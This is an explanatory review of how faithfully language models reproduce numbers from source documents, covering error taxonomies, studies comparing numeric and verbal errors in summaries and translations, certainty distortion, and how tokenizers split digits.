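# Numerical fidelity in language model outputs, and whether numbers drift more than prose

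## What is a faithful number, and how does a language model write one?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time, choosing each piece by how likely it is to come next. People use these programs to summarise reports, rewrite documents and describe tables, and most of that material contains numbers. Numerical fidelity is the degree to which the numbers in an output match the source in value, unit, scale and the thing they describe. Sometimes the model changes a value, and the output still reads as fluent and plausible and carries no warning. This is called a silent alteration. Researchers want to know how common silent alterations are, what causes them, and whether numbers are altered more than the words around them.

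An invented firm makes the definitions concrete. Its annual report contains one table:

| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue ($ million) | 1,284.6 | 1,348.2 | +4.95% |

The percentage is the rise of 63.6 divided by the 2023 figure.

The 2024 figure has a value (1,348.2), a scale (millions), a unit (dollars) and a referent, the thing it describes, which here is this firm's revenue in 2024. A faithful summary keeps these together, though it may restate them. For example, "$1,348,200 thousand" has different digits and a different scale word but is the same sum of money. A summary may also contain a figure that is not in the table, such as "revenue grew by $63.6 million", if it follows from the table by correct arithmetic.

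A faithful number matches the source, even when the source is wrong. Suppose a misprint had changed the growth figure to 5.95%. A faithful summary would report 5.95% and might add that the two revenue figures imply 4.95%. A summary that gave 4.95% without comment would be right about the firm but unfaithful to the document, and an auditor relying on the summary to find misprints would miss this one. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a similar case, in which the source dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model gives the true but unfaithful answer of 1998.

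Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, call a model faithful if it follows its input or says openly that it has not. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents and had models summarise them. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models had learned in one version and usually conflicted with it in the other. Every model with alignment training (the later training that makes a model helpful and safe) was less faithful to the conflicting version, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points under a plain prompt. The failures ranged from hedging and refusal to stating the reverse of the source without saying so. Only some of the claims were mathematical, so the experiment gives no rate of unfaithfulness for numbers, but it does show that models sometimes override a source they have read correctly.

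### Copying, calculating and remembering

Numerical fidelity is distinct from skill at mathematics, though the two are easy to confuse. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) separates basic numeracy from mathematical reasoning and divides numeracy into representational and procedural grounding. Representational grounding means mapping a numeral to an internal representation that preserves its size and order and treats 0.5, ½ and 50% as the same quantity. A model that ranks 9.11 above 9.9 has failed at this. Procedural grounding means executing arithmetic correctly, including on numbers longer than those in training, so an error in a long addition is a procedural failure.

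A language model can copy "1,348.2" into a sentence faithfully without numeracy, but it needs numeracy when its output departs from the exact string. Writing the figure as "$1.3 billion" requires converting units and rounding, and calculating a growth rate requires subtraction and division.

There is some direct evidence that a model can improve at answering questions about numbers without improving at copying them. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied data referencing errors, in which a model cites a table's contents wrongly or leaves out a part that the task requires. They compared a general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with Table-R1-Zero-7B, a version of it trained further on table tasks. Accuracy on a standard set of table questions rose from 43.32% to 76.10%, while the share of responses with at least one referencing error rose from 17.56% to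 19.29%. Longer answers offer more chances for error, so the small increase may mean little.

The other related ability is recall. A model can answer "What was the firm's revenue in 2024?" without a document, using whatever its training left in its parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) calls this ability parametric factuality. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 2,104 factual questions that models had to answer unaided, and separately scored whether long answers stayed within a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1 on recall and 36.2 on the document test, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7 and 69.9. The two scales are not comparable, but the ranking of the models reverses, which could not happen if both tests measured the same ability. The document test covers claims of every kind, so it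 is only indirect evidence about numbers.

### How a number goes wrong

Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, had language models summarise the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator, then sorted the wrong numbers by hand. They define a numeric hallucination as a value in the output that is inconsistent with the source data or unsupported by it, and distinguish four types. A fabricated number corresponds to nothing in the report. An arithmetic error comes from an incorrect calculation on values in the report. A rounding error is a discrepancy caused by rounding. A context mismatch attaches a value from the report to the wrong thing, as when $75 million of profit becomes $75 million of debt.

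Here is how those types fit some sentences that a model might write about the invented firm:

| Sentence in the summary | What happened | Type of numeric hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue reached $1,348.2 million in 2024. | Exact copy | None |
| Revenue reached $1.3 billion in 2024. | Legitimate rounding | None |
| Revenue reached $1.4 billion in 2024. | Rounding in the wrong direction | Rounding error |
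| Revenue reached $1,384.2 million in 2024. | Two digits changed places | Fabricated number, as the nearest fit |
| Revenue reached $1,284.6 million in 2024. | Wrong-cell error: the 2023 figure | Context mismatch |
| Revenue reached $1,348.2 in 2024. | Scale error: "million" is missing | No type of its own |
| Revenue rose 4.7% in 2024. | Division by the 2024 figure | Arithmetic error |
| Operating profit reached $212 million in 2024. | The table contains no profit figure | Fabricated number |

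A careful reader would miss some of these errors. The transposed figure is only 2.7% too high, but anyone who computed growth from it would get 7.75%. The wrong-cell error is even harder to catch, because searching the source for "1,284.6" finds a match. Yang and colleagues have a similar but broader category, incorrect citation, which covers wrong values, confused rows or columns, and invented table contents.

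Conversely, a number that doesn't appear in the source is often faithful to it. Cao and colleagues traced about 86% of such numbers in Claude 2.0's summaries to simple operations such as rounding, taking a difference or computing a rate of change. They count a correct change of unit, from millions to billions, as competent handling. One of the arithmetic errors they identified also contains a correct unit conversion. The report listed term loans of $300,000 and $250,000, in thousands, and the summary correctly converted to millions but gave the total as $600 million instead of $550 million.

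The boundaries between the four types are not always sharp. An example of context mismatch in the paper is a summary stating that subscriptions made up 89% of 2018 revenue, when the report gave 89% for both 2018 and 2017. That summary appears to be true but incomplete.

The lack of a separate type for scale errors might not matter if models rarely make them, as one comparison suggests. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 375 wrong answers to questions with numerical answers in HaluEval, a collection of model errors. Most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones, while slips in digits and units were more typical of human writers. However, HaluEval's makers deliberately induced its errors, so they are weak evidence of the errors models make on their own.

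*Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models translated numbers with large units correctly only 81.9% of the time from English to Chinese and 78% in the other direction, while the best model averaged above 96% across all kinds of numbers. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands, so the translator has to shift the decimal point. Scale errors are probably most common where the output has to change the unit, as when a summary converts millions to billions.

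How far to round a number depends on what the reader needs it for. If revenue grew from $1,284.6 million to $1,348.2 million between two years, both figures round correctly to $1.3 billion, because both lie between $1.25 billion and $1.35 billion. But a sentence that gives $1.3 billion for both years hides the growth, which may be the only thing the reader wanted to know.

Models seem to be lenient about how closely numbers must match. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) describes a case in which a model had to judge whether a citation reported a figure correctly. The model computed the difference between 1593 and 1315 as 278, then accepted the citation's 300 as "a reasonable approximation". Its arithmetic was correct, but its standard was too loose for the task, although "about 300" would be fine in casual prose. Any automatic check needs a tolerance set in advance.

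An older classification, which covers statements of any kind, sorts errors by their relation to the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. Two of its examples of intrinsic hallucination are altered numbers: a vaccine approval moved from 2019 to 2021, and a basketball team's record of 18 wins and 5 losses reported as 18–4. The transposed, wrong-cell, scale and arithmetic errors above are all intrinsic. The profit figure is extrinsic because it might even be true, and the table offers no way to tell.

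Not everyone uses the terms this way. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the model's training data, and its intrinsic kind includes statements that the input neither supports nor contradicts, so the profit figure could change category. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) notes that numerical hallucination has no universally accepted definition, and says the term covers errors such as miscounting, incorrect reproduction and fabricated values. Two studies that both report a rate of "numerical hallucination" may therefore have counted different events. Ji and colleagues' definitions suit summaries and rewrites best, because anyone can check the output against the source.

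### From table to sentence

Before a model processes any text, a fixed procedure splits it into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or one to three digits. Whole words would make a poor unit because a model built on them would keep meeting new ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) say in *Speech and Language Processing* that vocabulary grows a little faster than the square root of a text's length. A model that uses smaller pieces can combine them to represent new words. Numbers are an extreme case of the same problem, since nobody could list them all. If digits are grouped in up to threes (models differ), "1,348.2" becomes five tokens: 1, a comma, 348, a point and 2.

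Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

The table affects those probabilities through attention, the mechanism by which a model brings information from earlier tokens to the current position. O'Connor (2025), in *Transformers (II)*, illustrates the need for it with the word "bank", which means a riverside or a financial institution depending on the words nearby. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the matches into weights with softmax, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

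$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. When the model has written "In 2024 revenue reached $1,", a faithful continuation depends on heavy weight for the 2024 cell and little for its neighbour. The two cells share a row, a unit and a format, and only the column heading separates them.

The program then chooses a token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. This tends to produce dull and repetitive text, so most systems sample instead, drawing a token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, and a low temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 draft of the same textbook, the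 top word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1.

In an invented example, a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to the correct token 348, 0.02 to 284 and 0.01 to 384. Sampling at temperature 1 produces a wrong figure 3% of the time, so a summary with forty such numbers has only a 30% chance of getting them all right. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results, reducing the error rate to about one in 1,900. But if the model attends to the wrong part of the source and gives 284 the highest probability, greedy decoding writes the wrong figure every time, and lowering the temperature makes sampling more likely to produce it.

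A wrong digit also becomes part of the text the model continues from. If the model writes 384, a later sentence may well give growth of 7.75%, which agrees with the altered revenue and makes the error harder to spot. Yang and colleagues observed that in table tasks, models often repeated their first referencing error, relying more on their own earlier output than on the table.

Sampling a less probable token is less likely to change the meaning of prose than the value of a number. If the draw yields "climbed" where "reached" was more probable, the sentence means much the same, but after "$1," only one continuation preserves the figure. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, does not account for this difference. The model's penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. These penalties are averaged over all tokens equally,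 so a digit in a revenue figure has the same weight as a comma.

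## Are numbers altered more often than words?

The claim that numbers drift more than prose could mean that models change numbers more often than words, or that a changed number is more often a mistake than a changed word. The second can be true without the first, because replacing a word with a synonym usually preserves the meaning. Suppose a model changes 10% of the words from a source and 1% of the numbers. If one changed word in twenty alters the meaning and every changed number is wrong, the model gets 0.5% of the words and 1% of the numbers wrong. Its error rate is then twice as high for numbers as for words, even though it changes numbers a tenth as often.

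In general:

$$\text{error rate} = \text{rate of departure from the source} \times \text{share of departures that change the meaning}$$

The second factor is close to one for numbers, although correct rounding and unit conversion lower it. It varies for words, because a synonym is harmless but changing "rose" to "fell" or "may" to "will" is not.

### Errors per number, per summary or per thousand words

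Studies also divide their errors by different things, such as numbers, summaries or words. The financial-report study by Cao and colleagues is a good illustration of how much this choice matters. One of the researchers checked every number in 20 summaries from each model by hand, and found that 6.48% were wrong for Claude 2.0, 3.97% for Claude 2.1 and 5.74% for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 wrote longer summaries with about half as many numbers, so other units give a different ranking:

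| Model | Wrong per 100 numbers | Wrong numbers per summary | Wrong numbers per 1,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2.0 | 6.48 | 0.72 | 3.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.97 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 5.74 | 0.33 | 0.8 |

The last two columns combine the error rates with the average length and number count of each model's summaries. GPT-4 made more errors per number than Claude 2.1 but fewer per summary, because it used fewer numbers. The samples are small. The percentages correspond to about 16 wrong numbers out of 247, 10 out of 252 and 7 out of 122. Seven errors in 122 are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 11%.

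The most common error for all three models was a context mismatch, in which a real value was attached to the wrong thing. Fabricated numbers accounted for 0.81% of the total for Claude 2.0 and 0.79% for Claude 2.1, and GPT-4 had none.

Cao and colleagues did not check the non-numerical claims in the same summaries, so the study has no error rate for prose to compare with the rate for numbers. A 5% error rate for numbers would support the idea that numbers are altered more often than words if 1% of the other claims were wrong, but undermine it if 10% were.

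A like-for-like experiment would use documents in which each number has a matched word in the same sentence. The word would be about as rare as the number, take up as many tokens and have no acceptable substitute. Names of people and drugs would qualify, as would words like "rose" and "only". A model would summarise or rewrite the documents, and annotators would check every number and every matched word in its output against the source. The comparison would then be between

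$$r_{\text{number}} = \frac{\text{unfaithful numbers in the output}}{\text{all numbers in the output}} \quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{word}} = \frac{\text{unfaithful matched words in the output}}{\text{all matched words in the output}}$$

The researchers would have to record omissions separately, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score for numbers by leaving out the difficult ones. None of the studies below meets all these conditions, though some meet a few.

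### Early summarisation systems

Research on wrong numbers in summaries predates chatbots. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, studied systems trained on XSum, a collection of more than 200,000 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. One article described a new volcanic eruption and mentioned that an eruption in 2014 had killed more than a dozen people. In the system's summary, at least 11 people died in the new eruption. In another case, a fraud victim had lost 5,000, but the summary described hundreds of customers losing more than 100,000.

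The training data probably encouraged this. Each XSum summary is the article's opening sentence, which the dataset's makers removed from the text, so it often contains facts that the remaining text lacks. About 55% of XSum examples contain a quantity, but fewer than 16% of test-set summaries have quantities that also appear in the article. A system trained on such examples learns to write numbers that don't appear in the article.

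Zhao and colleagues chose quantities because a reader may overlook a wrong one unless it is wildly off, and because texts seldom refer back to a quantity with a pronoun, which makes quantities easier to check. They did not choose them for being more error-prone than words, and noted that systems frequently hallucinate people's names as well.

White (2022), in *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models*, looked inside eight summarisation models for a cause of wrong numbers in summaries. He trained small networks to recover values such as "10.3%" from the output of each model's encoder, the part that reads the source. For percentages up to 99.9, the typical error ranged from 4.6 for the best encoder to 11.7 for the worst, while random vectors gave 9.4. Some encoders therefore provided less usable information about the number than random vectors did. White inferred that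 encoders contribute to the wrong numbers, but he ran no equivalent test on words and did not count errors in the summaries.

### Wrong numbers and wrong words in the same text

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, came closer to a comparison because their annotators marked wrong numbers, names and words in the same texts. The texts were 21 basketball game reports, averaging 289 words, that three neural systems wrote from tables of game statistics. Three paid annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per report. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words, with the rest in smaller categories.

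Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, applied the same procedure to more reports for a shared task, a competition in which several teams test their methods on the same data. The 60 training reports contained 474 wrong numbers, 317 wrong names and 334 wrong words. The averages per report differ by system:

| System | Wrong numbers | Wrong names | Wrong words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
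| Recurrent network, 2017 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Recurrent network, 2019 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Transformer, 2020 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Wrong numbers are the most common type of error in every row, but their lead almost disappears with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each row covers only 20 reports.

These are also counts, not rates, and basketball reports contain many numbers. Thomson and Reiter's paper on the shared task includes a short sample report, compiled from several systems' output to illustrate the error types. Three of its 11 numbers are wrong (27%), as are three of its 31 ordinary words (10%). However, most of the 31 are words like "the" and "at", which could hardly be wrong. Only about ten, such as "defeated" and "leading", express a claim about the game, so their error rate is about 30%, close to the rate for numbers.

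Whether a mistake counts as a wrong number or a wrong word also depends partly on convention. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill. This could count as two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told their annotators to choose the reading with the fewest corrections, which makes it a wrong name and lowers the count of wrong numbers. Cao and colleagues would call the same mistake a context mismatch and count it as a number error.

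Other conventions raise the count of wrong numbers, because the category includes spelled-out numbers, ordinals and "a" where it means one. Only 270 of the 474 wrong numbers were in digits, fewer than the 334 wrong words. Many of the wrong words were also numerical claims. The most common was "led", with 40 errors, usually because another player or team had the higher figure. Another 23 errors involved "double-double", which means that a player reached ten or more in exactly two of five statistics, so misusing it is a counting error.

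Some of these errors are not failures of fidelity. The annotators checked whether each statement was true of the game, not whether it agreed with the system's input. The systems had no information about upcoming games but often wrote about them, guessing the day and the opponent. Wrong days of the week, which counted as names, made up 128 of the 317 wrong names.

Wrong words are also easier to miss than wrong numbers. In the 2020 study, all three annotators agreed on 67% of the number errors but only 36% of the word errors. The best automatic checker in the shared task found 78% of the wrong numbers and 51% of the wrong words. Studies that use similar methods will probably undercount wrong words, which may explain some of the apparent excess of wrong numbers.

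### Newer summaries and translations

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, used software to sort the errors in summaries of 800 articles into names, relations (who did what to whom) and quantities. Quantities made up 17.5% to 19.8% of the errors in news, medical and legal texts, but 39.2% in financial texts. The financial articles also contained more numbers, with 12.7 per 1,000 words compared with 4.8 to 7.8 in the other fields. Much of the difference could therefore come from having more numbers to get wrong, without a higher error rate per number.

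These shares are weak evidence about current models. Katwe and colleagues used only two language models for these articles, BART and T5, both older systems, and one of the comparison sets consisted of human summaries with deliberately swapped numbers. Their software also accepts any number within 5% of one in the source, so it would accept the transposed revenue figure of $1,384.2 million in the previous section's invented annual report. Regardless of the shares, it is useful to know that the scores for names, relations and quantities were almost uncorrelated (0.148 on average), so correct names in a summary are little assurance that its numbers are correct.

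Some recent classifications have no category for numbers. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) sorted the errors in model-written summaries of whole books and found that 95% were extrinsic, or unsupported additions. Errors in relations and entities made up 99% of the rest, which were intrinsic. Any altered numbers are counted within those categories.

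Translation provides the nearest thing to a matched test. Wisniewski, Pokrywka and Rostek (2025), in *Do Not Change Me*, built 36,000 sentences in English, German, Polish and Ukrainian, each containing one string that a translator should copy unchanged. They ran the sentences through eight translation systems and counted how often the string came out identical. The averages across systems, and the scores of the two best, were:

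| Type of string | Average of eight systems | EuroLLM 9B | Google Translate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IP address | 91.8% | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Phone number | 91.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| ISBN (book number) | 90.7% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Code mixing letters and digits | 83.2% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| IBAN (bank account number) | 82.9% | 98.6% | 95.5% |
| Email address | 80.1% | 92.1% | 85.7% |
| Social media handle | 77.1% | 96.2% | 88.1% |
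| Web address | 76.3% | 95.2% | 88.5% |

The strings made mostly of digits were preserved most often, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. A likely reason is that email addresses and handles contain words, which a translation system may translate or respell, while phone numbers contain nothing to translate. Wisniewski and colleagues left out dates and ordinary numbers because their correct format varies between languages. The test therefore measures only how well systems copy digits, and it covers only Google Translate and models of up to nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

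Models make more errors on ordinary numbers when they have to convert large units. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* found error rates of up to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B on these conversions. The abstract gives no error rate for the surrounding words. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) describes that paper as apparently the only systematic study of how models translate numbers.

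### How prose changes

A summary can keep every number intact and still misreport its source. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied certainty distortion, a change in how confidently a text states a claim. In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray, and a model's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

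They gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The models either paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for a different audience, turning the scientific sentences into newspaper copy and the medical ones into text for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty, without knowing which was which. Its judgments matched the human consensus better than the average individual annotator's did, although the annotators often disagreed.

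Certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases, as many as 75% of the newspaper versions, and 12.5% to 38.3% of the radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models were not consistently better. On newspaper rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty 55.7% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 74.8% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its smallest version.

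Greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, which rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause. A low temperature can prevent an occasional wrong digit, but it may therefore make certainty distortion worse.

Belem and colleagues also had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output. Most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first rewrite, while changes in radiology sentences accumulated over successive rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain than the original after one rewrite and 40% after five. The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedging expressions per hundred words, so there was more hedging to remove, but the experiment does not establish that this caused the difference.

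These percentages are not directly comparable with the 4% to 6.5% of wrong numbers in financial summaries, because the judge counted even slight shifts in certainty, most of which do less harm than a wrong revenue figure. The results for whole documents are slightly more comparable, because they count individual claims and sentences within a longer text. There, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts, but only 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. The researchers have not yet fully validated this version of the measure against human judgments.

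Summaries also widen the scope of claims. Suppose a study finds that a drug reduced pain in 43 adults over six weeks, and the summary states that the drug reduces pain. That claim is much broader than the study's finding, even though the summary contains no wrong numbers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

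Zahraei and colleagues counted how often models stated the opposite of a source without signalling the change. Tulu 3 70B did this for 46.9% of the documents that made false or biased claims about sensitive subjects such as health, up from 6.2% before a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Silent reversal was much rarer with real posts containing health misinformation, at two in 4,592 responses. The models more often weakened the claims in these posts, for example by writing "alleges" where the source had "confirmed". The usual change in the certainty study was in the opposite direction, and Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link there between what a model believed and the direction in which it changed the certainty.

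Zahraei and colleagues also asked models to answer a question about each document in one sentence. When a document contradicted what the models had learned, faithfulness fell on average by 30.6 percentage points for sensitive subjects and by 9.5 points for facts and mathematics. The subject of a claim, and whether it contradicts what the model has learned, can therefore greatly affect faithfulness even when no numbers are involved.

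### How much of the claim survives?

A comparison also needs a baseline for how often models alter ordinary prose when copying it. Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) produced one as a by-product in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, where they trained three models to reproduce persuasive essays word for word while tagging the claims and premises. GPT-2 altered 0.23% of the tokens and OPT altered 0.89%. For Llama 3, the paper's text gives 7.2% and its breakdown adds up to 7.9%, but most of the alterations were generation failures such as malformed tags and repetitive loops. Llama 3 replaced a word with a related one in only 0.28% of cases.

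These rates are close to the share of fabricated numbers in the financial summaries, which ranged from zero to 0.81%. The similarity is weak evidence on its own, because the tasks and models differ and each Claude model fabricated only about two numbers. Still, it doesn't suggest that models invent numbers more often than they garble words. Elguendouze and colleagues did not report numbers separately, although doing so would have supplied most of the missing experiment.

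There is little evidence that models change numbers more often than words. The best support for this claim is the basketball reports, but they come from obsolete systems. The translation test suggests the opposite, as does DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of repeated document editing in which structured domains can fare better than prose.

A changed number is almost certainly more likely to be a mistake than a changed word, because so few changes to a number are harmless. But the prose in a summary still isn't safe to trust, because the words that express certainty and scope change often and are harder to check than numbers.

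Whether a model is copying or transforming information may matter more than whether that information is in numbers or words. Models mostly copy phone numbers and essay text correctly. They make more errors when they have to convert a unit, calculate a total, or match a value to the right year or player. Numbers in reports often need this kind of handling, so they could seem more error-prone than words even if models copy both equally well.

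## Does splitting numbers into tokens cause errors?

Tokenizers usually split long numbers into pieces, sometimes in places that make no arithmetical sense, and people often blame this for wrong numbers. There is good evidence that these splits have caused errors in addition, but much weaker evidence that they cause errors in copying, which matters more for a summary.

### Where the cuts fall

Older tokenizers treat numbers like any other text. Most use byte pair encoding, which Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts*. The method starts with single characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. A string of digits therefore gets its own token only if it was common enough in the sample. In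 GPT-3's vocabulary, 710 has a token but 711 does not, and four-digit numbers split in different places depending on their digits.

Newer tokenizers split numbers by fixed rules. Some give every digit its own token, so 1234567 becomes seven tokens. Others have a token for each of the 1,110 possible strings of one, two or three digits, and split longer numbers into groups of three digits. They normally start from the left, which gives 123|456|7. Starting from the right would give 1|234|567, which matches how people group digits with commas.

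The direction matters when a model adds numbers of different lengths, such as 1234567 and 654321:

| Number | Cut from the left | | | Cut from the right | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1234567 | 123 | 456 | 7 | 1 | 234 | 567 |
| 654321 | 654 | 321 | | | 654 | 321 |
| Sum: 1888888 | 188 | 888 | 8 | 1 | 888 | 888 |

If the numbers are cut from the right, each token in the sum is the total of the tokens above it: 567 + 321 = 888 and 234 + 654 = 888. If they are cut from the left, adding the tokens in each column does not give the right sum, because 123 counts ten-thousands while 654 counts thousands.

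A token with $r$ digits after it represents its face value times $10^r$. Cutting an $n$-digit number into groups of three from the left leaves $n - 3k$ digits after the $k$-th full group, so the same token represents different amounts in numbers of different lengths. Cutting from the right makes $r$ a multiple of three, so each token represents a number of ones, thousands, millions and so on.

Both regular schemes are in use. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) inspected the published vocabularies of common model families and found single-digit tokens in Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma up to version 3 and Qwen up to version 2.5, and multi-digit tokens in Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. OpenAI's recent open models also have a token for every number of one to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer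 Language Models* (2026).

Closed models are harder to classify. The blog post *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) lists GPT-3.5 and later, Claude 3 and later, and Gemini as using tokens of up to three digits. The entry for Gemini is surprising, since Google's open Gemma models use single digits. The entry for Claude may be out of date, because Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 (Willison, 2026).

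### The comma experiment

Singh and Strouse tested whether splitting numbers into tokens from the right would improve addition in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They could not change the tokenizer, so they added commas to the numbers. The vocabulary has no token that combines digits with a comma, so writing 8302080 as 8,302,080 forces the tokenizer to split the number from the right.

They used 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, and showed the model up to eight solved examples first. With eight examples, the versions of March 2023 scored as follows:

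| Model | Without commas (cut from the left) | With commas (cut from the right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

GPT-3.5 did about as well with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs in place of the commas, which suggests that commas did not help simply because they are familiar. Commas might also have helped by adding tokens, since each extra token gives the model another round of computation. To test this, Singh and Strouse added spaces around the plus and equals signs, or put separators at the left-hand cuts. Neither change recovered the lost accuracy.

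On a larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5 did almost as well without commas as with them when the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers added. When the sum was longer than both, its accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. An extra digit in the sum shifts the token boundaries by one place, so the tokens in the answer no longer line up with those in the question.

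The number of carries made no clear difference to accuracy, although people find sums with many carries harder. When the numbers were written with commas, the model got 25 of the 1,300 problems wrong. In 24 of those, a digit at the end of a token was off by one, as would happen if the model missed a carry from the next group.

These results are now dated. The gap between the two formats shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and widened again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suspected that larger models overcome a poor split more easily, but OpenAI had not published the models' sizes.

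Later work has mostly studied small models, because researchers can train them with different tokenizers and keep everything else the same. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to three billion parameters on addition and multiplication, using tokens of one, two or three digits. They aligned the tokens with place value, so misalignment could not explain any difference. Single-digit tokens still did best overall, especially on numbers longer than those in training. The gap was smaller in larger models, but longer tokens never clearly beat single digits.

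Baeumel and colleagues suggest an explanation: the same sum is harder to learn when the model writes the answer as one token instead of digit by digit. If the right answer is 578, a model that writes single digits makes three choices from ten options each, and training corrects each choice separately. A model that writes the whole number as one token has to choose from a thousand options at once, and training gives it no credit for a near miss such as 579.

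To test this, they trained tiny models on three-digit addition and varied how the models read and wrote numbers. The accuracies below are averages over the five best saved versions of each design:

| | Writes single digits | Writes whole numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads single digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Reads whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the way a model writes numbers matters and the way it reads them largely does not. Their training curves support this, but their table supports it less clearly, because the two mixed designs are almost equally accurate and only the model that both reads and writes numbers whole falls far behind. The models wrote their digits in reverse order, which makes carrying easier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about ordinary text.

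There is less evidence for recent large models. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 and found that each had different weaknesses. Claude could accurately compare much longer decimals than the other two, while Gemini was best at counting digits. Ni attributes these differences to the tokenizers, but the models also differ in training data, size and design. Of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed, 83 also compared models that split digits into tokens differently, without mentioning the difference. Neither they nor Ni repeated the comma experiment on a current model, which would take few resources.

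### How a model stores digits

The tokenizer only determines what enters the model. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and transforms that list layer by layer. These lists could store the overall size of a number in the text or each of its digits separately.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found evidence for the wheels. They trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal state, on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each probe looked for one digit $t$ as a point on a circle:

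$$\text{circle}(t) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right]$$

The probes looked for each digit on its own circle, where 9 sits next to 0. Trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others, the probes recovered every digit for 91% of the numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. A probe that looked for the whole value on a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

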